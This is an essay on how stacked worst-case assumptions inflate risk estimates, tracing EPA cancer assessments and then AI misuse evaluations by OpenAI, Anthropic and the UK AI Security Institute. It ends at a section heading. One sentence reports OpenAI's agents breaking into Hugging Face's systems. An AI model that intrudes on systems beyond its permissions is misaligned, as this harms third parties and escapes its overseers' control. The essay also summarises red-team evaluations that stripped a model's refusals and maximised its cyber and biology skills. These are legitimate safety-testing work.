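# Compounded conservatism: stacking worst-case assumptions in risk assessment, from toxic chemicals to AI misuse

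## What compounded conservatism is

Compounded conservatism is the extra caution that builds up in a risk estimate when an assessor combines several conservative assumptions. A conservative assumption is an input that the assessor deliberately sets so that the estimated risk is more likely to be too high than too low. Each input may be only a little high, but if the estimate is a product of those inputs, the excesses multiply. The estimate can then exceed the likely risk by a much larger factor than any single input exceeds its own likely value. A stack is the set of conservative assumptions used in one assessment.

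Much of the argument about such stacks concerned cancer. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other federal agencies estimated how many cancers various chemicals might cause, and economists and scientists disagreed over whether the estimates were far too high.

*The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article by the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser, gives a simple illustration. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. The expected value, or mean, is the average of a quantity's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A reviewer looking at any one factor might well accept a doubling. If each factor were only one and a half times too high, the estimate would still be about 7.6 times the expected risk, and if each were three times too high,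 it would be 243 times. This arithmetic assumes independence because, if the factors tended to be high or low together, the mean of their product would generally differ from the product of their means.

The expected value already gives some weight to bad cases. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a chemical for which scientists see a 90 percent chance that the cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is then 1.9 in 100,000, almost double the most likely figure. An agency following the usual practice of the time would have reported 1 in 10,000, about five times the expected risk.

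### How assessors built a cancer estimate

A committee of the US National Academies set out the standard procedure in *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983). It has four steps: hazard identification (can the substance cause cancer at all?), dose-response assessment (how does the chance of cancer change with the dose?), exposure assessment (who takes in how much?) and risk characterization, which combines the previous two into an estimate. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) used the same four steps.

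The combining is mostly multiplication. In a chapter for Harrison's *Strategies for Dealing with Uncertainty in Individual Regulations* (1984), John Evans and Katherine Walker use a simple version:

risk = β × α × C

Here C is the concentration of the pollutant in air or water, α converts that concentration into a daily dose per kilogram of body weight, and β is the potency, the number of cancers per unit of dose. Assessors could rarely measure all three directly, so they had to build each one from further estimates, and for most of those they could choose either a mid-range value or a high one.

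The first step was estimating emissions. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, EPA often assumed that plants ran at full capacity, though few did, and sometimes used emission figures that predated improvements in technology. It assumed that new dyes would be used for 40 years, though their average economic life was less than a third of that. These errors tended to be largest early on, when EPA had the least data. In the late 1970s, for example, it gave high priority to benzene from plants making maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, based on emission estimates about five times its final ones.

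The assessor then used a computer model to predict how the pollutant would spread, and matched the predicted concentrations to the people living nearby. For the maleic anhydride plants, EPA used weather data from Pittsburgh, where it said conditions that maximize concentrations at ground level "are common". An industry critique using local weather for each plant suggested that the results were more than 50 percent too high on average. Industry had an obvious interest in that finding, but local data are better. For "maximum individual risk", EPA made the more extreme assumption that a person spends their whole life at the most polluted spot, never leaving for school or even going indoors.

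Adam Finkel, a risk researcher who defended much of the agencies' practice, describes nearly the same shortcut in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* (1989). The shortcut assumes that someone lives at the plant's boundary, downwind 24 hours a day. Finkel points out that the amount of caution in this assumption varies from site to site. The estimate may be nearly right if somebody does live near the boundary and far too high if nobody does, and a reader comparing estimates for two such sites cannot tell which is which.

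People's exposure differs partly because their lives differ. Risk assessors use the term variability for real differences like these between people, sites or (in other fields) attackers, which remain however much data is collected, though more data can describe them better. Finkel cites a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes in which radon, a natural radioactive gas, averaged about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20 percent of the homes exceeded that level. The average was therefore roughly the 80th percentile, the value below which 80 percent of the homes fell. A minority of very high readings had pulled it well above the level in a typical house.

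Dose-response was the hardest step. In the testing practice the National Academies describe, one group of rats or mice received the highest dose they could tolerate, a second group half of it, and a third none. Even the largest study on record, with 24,000 animals, could only measure the dose at which tumours became 1 percent more common. Regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. To estimate those risks, the assessor had to extend a curve far below the lowest dose tested. Several curves fitted the animal data about equally well but diverged widely at low doses.

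Agencies typically chose the "one-hit" model or a relative of it. This model assumes that a single molecule can start a cancer, which makes risk proportional to dose at low and moderate exposures. In nearly all the alternatives, risk falls faster than dose, and Nichols and Zeckhauser report that one-hit estimates were often hundreds or thousands of times higher than those from the alternatives. In a later case, the federal workplace safety agency ran five models for the metal cadmium, as Richard Belzer, an economist at the White House budget office, recounts in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991). Near the exposure limit the agency was proposing, two models gave a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000, a level that policymakers often treat as unacceptable, and two others gave essentially zero.

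Nobody knew which curve was right. This is an example of uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about a quantity and can be reduced with more data. Uncertainty remains even after the assessor has picked a curve, because the experiments are small. In an example of Finkel's, 5 rats in a group of 50 develop tumours. The best guess is that each rat had a 1 in 10 chance, but the result is only weak evidence against a chance several times larger. A bigger group would narrow the range of plausible chances.

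EPA dealt with this second problem by using an upper bound, a value that the assessor judges the true quantity unlikely to exceed. A common choice is the 95th percentile, which the assessor believes the true value has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. In practice, EPA took the steepest straight-line slope that the animal data could not rule out at the 95 percent confidence level. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that the resulting estimate was usually two or three times the best-fitting value, and occasionally several orders of magnitude higher. They also object that this method masked the deeper uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence level accounts for chance variation among the test animals, assuming the model is correct, but not for uncertainty about whether the model holds at low doses.

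The last step was to extrapolate from animals to people. Humans are much larger than mice, so the assessor scaled the dose by either body weight or body surface area. Surface area increases much less than weight from mouse to human, so scaling by surface area gives a higher estimate of human risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser put the difference at about 13-fold for mouse data and 6-fold for rat data, and Belzer gives a range of 7 to 12. EPA used surface area, although the National Academies found no established scientific basis for preferring either method.

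EPA also took its data from whichever species, strain or sex had reacted most strongly. The more kinds of animal a laboratory tests, the higher the highest result is likely to be, so a well-studied chemical could look worse than a poorly studied one for that reason alone. EPA also counted benign tumours together with malignant ones. It argued that benign tumours often progress to malignant ones, and it combined them only where this was "scientifically defensible". Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that most benign tumours never become malignant.

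### The perchloroethylene case

Perchloroethylene is a solvent that was used mainly for dry cleaning. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that a group of decision analysts estimated its cancer risk using two options for each of three factors: a linear or nonlinear dose-response curve, scaling by surface area or by weight, and data from a mouse study or a rat study. The highest estimate, which used the linear curve, surface area and the mouse study, was 35,000 times the lowest, which used the other three options. An agency following standard procedure would have chosen the cautious option for each factor and arrived at the highest estimate.

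The 35,000-fold range compares the highest estimate with the lowest, not with the expected risk, and according to the article, nobody could determine which set of assumptions gave the best estimate. Suppose scientists had given the highest estimate a 5 percent chance of being right. The expected risk would then have been at least one twentieth of that estimate, however low the others were, so the highest estimate could have exceeded the expected risk by a factor of 20 at most. The range is therefore better evidence of how little anyone knew, and of how much the choice of assumptions mattered, than of how much the agencies overestimated the risk.

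The choice of curve probably accounts for most of the range, since it alone could shift estimates by factors of hundreds or thousands. Evans and Walker, in Harrison's volume, use a three-factor formula to show how one factor can dominate the uncertainty. Suppose the assessor knows α to within a factor of 1.2, C to within a factor of 2 and the potency, β, to within a factor of 5. If the three errors are independent, the risk is uncertain by a factor of about 5.8, hardly more than the potency alone. Setting all three inputs to the top of their ranges would raise the estimate 12-fold (1.2 × 2 × 5). The gap between 5.8 and 12 is a small example of compounded conservatism. It arises because three independent errors seldom all reach the top of their ranges together.

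Smaller decisions also mattered. For benzene, EPA had studies of exposed workers and did not need to rely on rodent studies. Two of the agency's analysts still concluded that its estimate was four times too high, because it had underestimated the workers' exposure and counted some deaths that it should have left out. A physician working for industry said the estimate was 10 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that EPA, its analysts and the physician all used the same basic model and the same data.

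### Why agencies leaned high

The agencies' first reason for this was ignorance. In its 1986 guidelines, EPA described the mechanisms of cancer as "largely unknown", though it took this back in a later working paper reprinted by the National Academies. Regulators still had to decide what to do about particular chemicals. When science could not answer a question, assessors had to assume something to continue, and EPA wanted them to make the same assumptions each time. EPA called these assumptions "science policies" and acknowledged that they rested on its regulatory mission as well as the available evidence.

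Another consideration was which mistake would be worse. Studies of exposed people are slow and difficult, and cancer develops long after exposure. The National Academies committee did not want society to release new substances and find out years later that they were powerful carcinogens. Even Belzer, a severe critic of the resulting numbers, accepts that there is an ethical case against waiting for human "body counts". Some statutes also required caution. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires an "ample margin of safety" to protect public health.

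EPA still held this view two decades later. EPA staff wrote in *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004) that the agency's assessments should neither knowingly underestimate risks nor "grossly overestimate" them. This wording deliberately allows a moderate overestimate but not a known underestimate. The staff also denied that combining cautious defaults produced exaggerated results. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) replaced the 1986 rules but kept the upper bound. The headline figure in EPA's new draft assessment of perchloroethylene, also called tetrachloroethylene, was still defined as an upper bound. The National Academies' *Cancer Risk Estimates for Tetrachloroethylene* (2010) describes it as the upper bound of the extra lifetime cancer risk from continuously breathing air with one microgram of the solvent per cubic metre.

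Finkel makes a distinction that helps in judging any stack of cautious assumptions. Some are gratuitous, such as a worst case about exposure that reliable data could easily refute. Others respond to a real gap in knowledge, such as the upper limit on a slope fitted to data from 50 rats, because further study might well show that the truth is worse than the best guess. Finkel complains that critics attacked both kinds without distinguishing them. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that the caution was hidden inside the estimate, not that regulators were careful about cancer. The officials making the decision usually saw one "plausible upper bound" and rarely learned the range of plausible values or the most likely one.

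### The same structure in AI misuse

An assessment of AI misuse estimates how likely it is that somebody will use an AI system to cause serious harm, and the assessor has to fill a similar series of gaps with assumptions about the threat actor, elicitation and the pathway. The threat actor is the person or group assumed to misuse the system, with stated money, skill, time and equipment. Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting the best performance out of the model through prompting, tools or further training. The pathway is the sequence of steps from intention to harm. Assuming a very well-resourced actor, the strongest possible elicitation and the easiest pathway is cautious at every point, much like assuming that a plant runs at full capacity next to a person who never goes indoors. How far the caution compounds depends on how extreme each assumption is and on whether the three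 tend to occur together.

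## Deciding whether the assessment needs an upper bound or a best estimate

Whether stacking conservative assumptions is a mistake depends on what the estimate is for. People use risk assessments to screen out things that are safe even under harsh assumptions, to rank risks, to set a threshold above which someone must act, and to weigh safeguards against their cost. An upper bound works well for screening but badly for ranking risks or weighing costs. It works for setting thresholds only if everyone knows how much margin it already contains.

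### Screening and rule-out arguments

Suppose a regulator ignores any lifetime cancer risk below 1 in 100,000. The assessor sets every input high and gets 1 in 1,000,000. If the inputs are high, the true risk is almost certainly lower still, and nobody needs to spend money finding out how much lower. A screening assessment has to be conservative, because a lenient one could clear an exposure that deserved a full study. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix by one member of a divided committee, makes this argument, and the whole committee agreed on this point.

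Now suppose the stacked assumptions give an estimate of 20 in 100,000, which is 20 times the cut-off. If the assessor doubled five independent factors, as in the previous section's illustration, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. The expected risk is then about 0.6 in 100,000, and the chemical passes. For another chemical with the same result, the "high" inputs might be nearly right, and the risk would be about 20 times the cut-off. Because the screening result is the same in both cases, a high result justifies little more than a closer look.

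AI developers use the same logic. Many commit to adding safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. In a rule-out argument, the developer argues that a model is below the threshold because it fails even under conditions that favour the attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that writes and runs code, shows how benchmarks can rule out "High" cyber capability, a level that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It picked one benchmark for each skill and treated excellent results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fell short on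 any of them was below High. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, fell short on consistency.

A pass is much less informative than a failure, because the tests are easier to pass than a real attack is to carry out. OpenAI's simulated network had no defenders and lacked much of the clutter of a real network. The hacking puzzles followed pre-scripted attack paths, and OpenAI's scoring allowed the model a dozen attempts at each. In biology, when OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that it doesn't mistake reluctance for inability.

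One condition in the consistency test, however, made the model's task harder than a real attacker's. The model had to probe open-source web applications without seeing their source code, which an attacker could download. Failure under that handicap would be weaker grounds for ruling anything out. Anyone relying on a rule-out argument has to look for such handicaps, as well as for pathways that no test covers.

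### Ranking risks

Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B. A is twice as dangerous as B, but the assessor overstates A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. If B's true risk is 1 unit, A's is 2, and the estimates are 4 for A and 10 for B. The regulator therefore believes B is two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides and the regulator bans B, farmers will use more of A, and people will be in more danger.

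If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking of risks would stay the same. But overstatement tends to be greater for risks that are less well understood, so an agency that always takes the top of the range will tend to rank the least understood risks highest. Nichols and Zeckhauser contrast carcinogens with car accidents, where good statistics on deaths limit exaggeration. In the debate over air bags, people regarded estimates that differed by a factor of two as very far apart, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more.

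Lead in petrol is a real example. In 1985, the EPA decided to tighten the limit sharply. It estimated that 150,000 fewer children would have potentially hazardous blood lead levels, and that the change might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that the change was likely to increase the amount of benzene.

EPA had produced the two risk estimates differently. For benzene, it started with data on workers exposed to several hundred parts per million, extrapolated linearly down to a few parts per billion, and applied the result to the entire US population. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found at or near existing exposures. It left out women because the study linking lead to blood pressure had found a statistically significant result only in men. It also left out non-white men and men outside the ages of 40 to 59 because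 the best data on cardiovascular risk covered neither group. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that the lead estimates would have been many times higher if EPA had extended them to everyone, as it did with benzene.

EPA made the right decision anyway. Even on the cautious estimate, benzene from service stations caused fewer than four cancers a year. Further analysis suggested that the new rule would reduce benzene overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded petrol. The case therefore shows how a misleading comparison can arise, but not that one led to a bad decision. Wider evidence comes from a review by John Morrall, which found that cancer rules tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. Misranking risks would produce that pattern, but the public may also be willing to pay more to avoid cancer.

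Finkel accepts the ranking objection. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), he calls it one of two "very potent" arguments that the critics he was answering had failed to mention. A shortcut like the plant-boundary assumption in the previous section could give one estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 10 chance. But he adds that switching to central values would not solve the problem, since ranking errors are common whichever summary number an agency uses. He would rather assessors estimate the ratio of the two risks and say how uncertain it is. The National Academies appendix does suggest calculating central estimates, but only for use in ranking.

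Finkel also concedes that conservative rules can discourage research. If an agency will always use whichever animal study gives the highest potency, a company that already has one study on file has no reason to pay for a second, which could only raise the estimate. An AI developer that reports the highest score from any elicitation method has a similar incentive not to try more methods, because each one can raise the score but never lower it.

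### Weighing safeguards against their cost

Officials deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price need to know how much harm it will prevent. The chemical in the previous section had a most likely risk of 1 in 100,000, an expected risk of 1.9 in 100,000 and a cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose one million people face this risk and a $100 million filter would remove it. The filter would prevent 100 cancers at $1 million each on the cautious estimate, 19 at about $5.3 million each on the expected risk, and 10 at $10 million each on the most likely risk. An official willing to pay up to $3 million to prevent a cancer would buy the filter only on the cautious estimate, and would probably not know that the estimate was cautious.

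In *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, Belzer (2012) argues more generally that decisions about how careful to be end up inside what looks like a scientific estimate, and then carry over into the analysis of costs and benefits.

Nichols and Zeckhauser use a choice between two chemicals to answer the common argument that officials should lean towards the high estimate because people dislike risk. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. A worst-case comparison makes B look ten times as dangerous as A. But 5 percent of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 20,000, so a person exposed to B is half as likely to get cancer. Disliking risk makes no difference here, because both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes, getting cancer or not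 getting it.

Risk aversion matters when the outcomes differ. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example is a homeowner who pays $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire. The expected loss is $100, and the homeowner pays the extra $100 to avoid a ruinous outcome. This is rational, and it does not require overestimating the chance of a fire.

They acknowledge that the expected value is hard to calculate. Nobody can work out objective probabilities for the most uncertain steps, such as extrapolating from rats to people, so they propose collecting subjective ones from several experts. They call full use of expected values a long-range goal. In the meantime, they want agencies to use more realistic exposure estimates and show officials a range of results.

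### The value judgement in every summary number

Finkel replies that no single number is neutral. Reporting the 95th percentile, he says, amounts to treating an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Raising an estimate slightly from the 95th percentile has a 95 percent chance of making an overestimate larger and a 5 percent chance of making an underestimate smaller. These effects balance only if each unit of underestimation is 19 times as bad as a unit of overestimation (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). At the 99th percentile, the ratio would be 99 to 1. An agency that stacks several upper bounds will often end up at a higher percentile than it chose for any one input, and so at a higher ratio than it intended.

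Choosing a best estimate instead of an upper bound also involves judgements. Using the median treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. Using the mode, or most likely value, minimizes the chance of being wrong but ignores the size of the error. Finkel thinks the mean makes sense for people who care about the size of errors, though he adds that even the mean may be too low if society would much rather overestimate a risk than underestimate it. This argument is a stronger reply to critics who want the most likely value than to Nichols and Zeckhauser, who ask for the mean.

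The choice between an upper bound and a best estimate depends partly on how strongly people prefer one error to the other. An industry coalition had mocked EPA's estimates by comparing them to an inflated forecast of a taxi ride to Dulles Airport. The National Academies appendix answered that most travellers want an inflated forecast, since they would rather be 10 minutes early for a plane than 10 minutes late. That is true, but travellers can plan better if they also know the usual time. If they know that the ride usually takes 40 minutes and sometimes takes 70, they can leave early for a flight and later for a lunch, whereas hearing only "70 minutes" would make them early for everything.

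The appendix's better argument is that nobody can calculate the mean without first exploring the high end. If a risk is either zero or some large value, the mean depends entirely on that value and its probability. An official who adds a safety margin to a central estimate without knowing how bad the plausible cases are is guessing how large the margin should be. The assessor therefore has to produce the upper bound either way, and the dispute is over whether officials should see only the upper bound.

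Finkel also objects to averaging rival theories. He points out that a 50% chance of winning a loaf of bread is not the same as half a loaf. In 1987 EPA proposed cutting its estimate of dioxin's potency 17-fold because the new figure was near the midpoint between two models. In one model any dose carries some risk, and in the other low doses carry none, so the midpoint was wrong if either model was right.

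This objection has little force for one person choosing between chemicals A and B, since only the chance of cancer matters, but it has more for an agency. With a million people exposed, A would cause about 100 cancers a year, while B would cause either 1,000 or none. (Nichols and Zeckhauser print these figures as 10 and 100, a slip that does not affect the comparison.) B is the better choice because its average is 50. But an official who saw only that average would not know that a study might find out whether the true number was zero or 1,000, and such a study could be worth a lot of money. The assessor should report the average for making the choice, along with the two possibilities and their probabilities.

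A margin of safety can go into the estimate, the threshold it is compared with, or both. Finkel suspects that regulators occasionally mistake an upper bound for a central estimate and then add a further margin to it. He regards that as a real bias, unlike the deliberate choice of a high percentile. An AI developer could also add two margins, by setting its capability threshold well below the level that worries it and then scoring its models' test results generously. Both precautions may be sensible, but readers can judge the total margin only if the developer discloses both.

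### When the harm would be a catastrophe

One part of Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument about carcinogens does not apply to AI. Some people believe that 1,000 deaths in a single accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and would accept more deaths on average to avoid the worst case. Nichols and Zeckhauser were sceptical of this view, but they also said the issue was largely irrelevant to environmental carcinogens, whose victims are few and widely dispersed. They cite an EPA study that estimated, even on the usual conservative assumptions, that several dozen airborne substances caused under 2,000 cancers a year, out of about 850,000 cancers of all kinds. Assessors of AI misuse can't set the issue aside, because for biological weapons in particular, their main worry is a single attack that kills a very large number of people.

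Nichols and Zeckhauser also argue that when people care more about an outcome, an assessment should give it more weight but should not raise the estimate of its probability. Even if a large accident is worse than the sum of its deaths, they say, that is no reason to exaggerate how likely it is. They say the same about people's special fear of cancer. Similarly, a school that cares most about its weakest readers should value their progress more highly when comparing reading programmes, but it should not overstate how well the programme designed for them works.

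An assessor can easily give extra weight to larger disasters openly, without changing their probabilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of one that kills 1,000,000 both have an expected toll of one death. Some observers, whom Nichols and Zeckhauser criticize, have argued that the perceived loss grows with the square of the number killed. On that view, the second prospect is 1,000 times worse than the first, although neither probability has changed. A reader who finds this weighting absurd can substitute another. If the assessor had multiplied the probability by 1,000 instead, the reader would not be able to undo it, and might use the inflated figure for other purposes, such as forecasting how often attacks will happen.

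When the possible harm is catastrophic, a "best estimate" of AI misuse has to mean the expected value, because the most likely outcome can leave out nearly all of the risk. Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of contributing to no deaths and a 1 percent chance of contributing to 100,000. The most likely toll is zero, but the expected toll is 1,000. A developer also can't count on its errors evening out over many cases, as an agency regulating dozens of chemicals might. That is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, which a developer can do while still reporting the probability honestly.

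In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster can be sensible, and gives terrorism as an example. He also says that people who find an outcome frightening tend to neglect how likely it is. He objects to a strong rule of "better safe than sorry" because precautions create risks too. Those risks matter most for cyber misuse, where a safeguard that blocks an attacker from finding a security flaw may also block the person trying to fix it.

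### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

AI developers often have to act before anyone can give a useful probability. OpenAI has repeatedly responded by taking the precaution of classifying a model as dangerous. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ties safeguards to levels of capability, with "Critical" above "High".

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This statement describes how OpenAI decided to act, but doesn't give the probability that the model had crossed the High threshold. It would be equally true whether that probability was 5 percent or 80 percent.

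Because of the decision, OpenAI trained the model to refuse prompts that might be intended to help somebody make a bioweapon, and set up systems to flag risky requests for expert review (Fortune, 2025). These restrictions presumably affected some biologists with legitimate questions. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls for the High level.

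The precaution then became routine. OpenAI repeated it in nearly the same words for GPT-5 in August 2025, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Every model OpenAI compared scored below the median expert on one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions and above the median expert on another.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Before then, OpenAI had been planning "as though each new model could reach" that level, without making a claim about any particular model. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of the benchmarks described above. In the system card, OpenAI said it could therefore no longer rule out High capability, but could not be certain that the model had it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim in a launch-day post, calling it the company's first model that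 "hits" High (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A reader who saw only his post would think OpenAI had established that the model was High, when it had only been unable to rule that out.

The effect on ordinary users seems to have been small. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, automated monitors send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills, and the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

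A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met it.

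The first statement reported that a screening test had not ruled out the capability, the second reported some evidence for it, and in the third, OpenAI judged that the model had it. It cited a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to use its own judgement to conclude that the model had the capability.

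OpenAI had already acted on the weakest of the three statements. On 7 August, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it later said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. Those pauses are harder to attribute to the classification, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

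Users also bear some of the burden. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and it expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that false alarms could interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. Some of the affected users will be defenders trying to fix security flaws.

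According to OpenAI, the August precaution turned out to be justified, and waiting for firmer evidence would have meant several more weeks of work under weaker controls. That supports using "cannot rule out" as a trigger for temporary, reversible measures. But a "cannot rule out" finding is a poor basis for comparing models, because a High label that OpenAI applied as a precaution looks the same as one based on strong evidence. It is also not enough to decide how long to keep restrictions that burden defenders. For that, a developer needs at least a rough probability that the model has the capability and an estimate of how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

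## Listing the worst-case assumptions in an AI misuse assessment

Anyone who wants to measure a stack of worst-case assumptions first has to know which assumptions are in it. In an AI misuse assessment, some may appear in the main text and others in a footnote, while the rest are never mentioned, so a reviewer often has to put the list together.

A good way to start is to list the events that must happen before the harm does. Somebody has to want to cause it, get hold of the model, get useful help from it and complete every step of the attack before anyone stops them. The chance of harm is the product of the chances of these events, each estimated as if the earlier ones had happened. If the assessor gives no figure for an event, this has the same effect as setting its chance at 1. A reviewer who checks each event will therefore find assumptions that nobody wrote down.

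For each assumption, the reviewer records:

- the quantity, described so that somebody could in principle measure it ("the attacker's computing budget", for example, rather than "sophistication")
- the value that the assessor chose
- where this value lies among the plausible ones, as a rough percentile if possible
- whether the plausible values differ because of variability or uncertainty
- whether the choice pushes the result up or down

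The hardest entry to fill in is where an assumption falls in the range of plausible values, because nobody has a representative sample of would-be attackers. A reviewer can often still tell a middling value from one that few attackers could reach, and should write "unknown" when they can't. Separating variability from uncertainty shows where further testing would help. The reviewer should also check whether each assumption raises or lowers the estimate, because one that sounds harsh doesn't always raise it.

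### What three organisations assumed

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Because the model is open-weight, anyone can download and modify it, and OpenAI has few ways to intervene afterwards. The researchers stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

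Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, explains how the company applied both thresholds. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the company's judgement on that later model.

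The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to complete control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives the results for that model, a predecessor of Mythos 5. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

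| Assessment | Attacker | Elicitation | Pathway | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues: gpt-oss, August 2025 | Technically skilled, with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch | OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, with refusals removed | Questions about key steps in biology; hacking puzzles and small simulated networks | On average below OpenAI's o3, a model that OpenAI had judged to be below High |
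| Anthropic: Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-1: people with basic technical training. CB-2: a well-resourced team | No safeguards; trials paired scientists with experts in using language models | The whole process of developing a weapon, on paper | Treated as CB-1. Below CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Makers of known weapons (CB-1) and of new ones (CB-2) | Compared with Mythos 5.1 across a set of evaluations | Chemical and biological weapons, known and new | Treated as CB-1. Not CB-2 |
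| AISI: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Someone who directs the model and already has access to the network | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | 32 steps with no active defenders | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI: newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, May 2026 | As in April | As in April | As in April | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Mythos Preview) and 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5) |

### The attacker's resources

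A seven-figure computing budget is far more than most people who might misuse a downloaded model could afford, but it would be small for a government weapons programme. This spread in budgets is variability, so the percentile is meaningless until the reviewer says which group of attackers it refers to.

OpenAI was worried about its High threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But nobody who could carry out the training that Wallace and colleagues describe is a novice. They acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have, and that this helps them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. That reasoning is sound when the aim is to rule out that a model reaches the threshold.

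The inventory, though, should list the person who modifies the model separately from the person who uses it, because they could be different people. A skilled person might publish a modified model for novices to download, and people have already published versions of other open-weight models that no longer refuse requests. It is much less clear that anyone would spend a seven-figure sum making a model better at biology and then give it away. A novice using a model that doesn't refuse is therefore a fairly ordinary case, but it is extreme to assume that the novice's model has had a million dollars of specialist training.

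Labels can also hide the value an assessor chose. Ten chemists with PhDs took part in Anthropic's chemical weapons trial, seven with access to the model and three with only the internet. In its biological trial, each of the five teams consisted of a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. Anthropic calls the participants in both trials "non-expert", presumably because they did not specialise in weapons. A reader who pictured somebody with an undergraduate degree, the attacker in the CB-1 threshold, would badly underestimate their training. It is safer to record qualifications, money, time and equipment than to use words like "novice" or "sophisticated".

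### The strength of the elicitation

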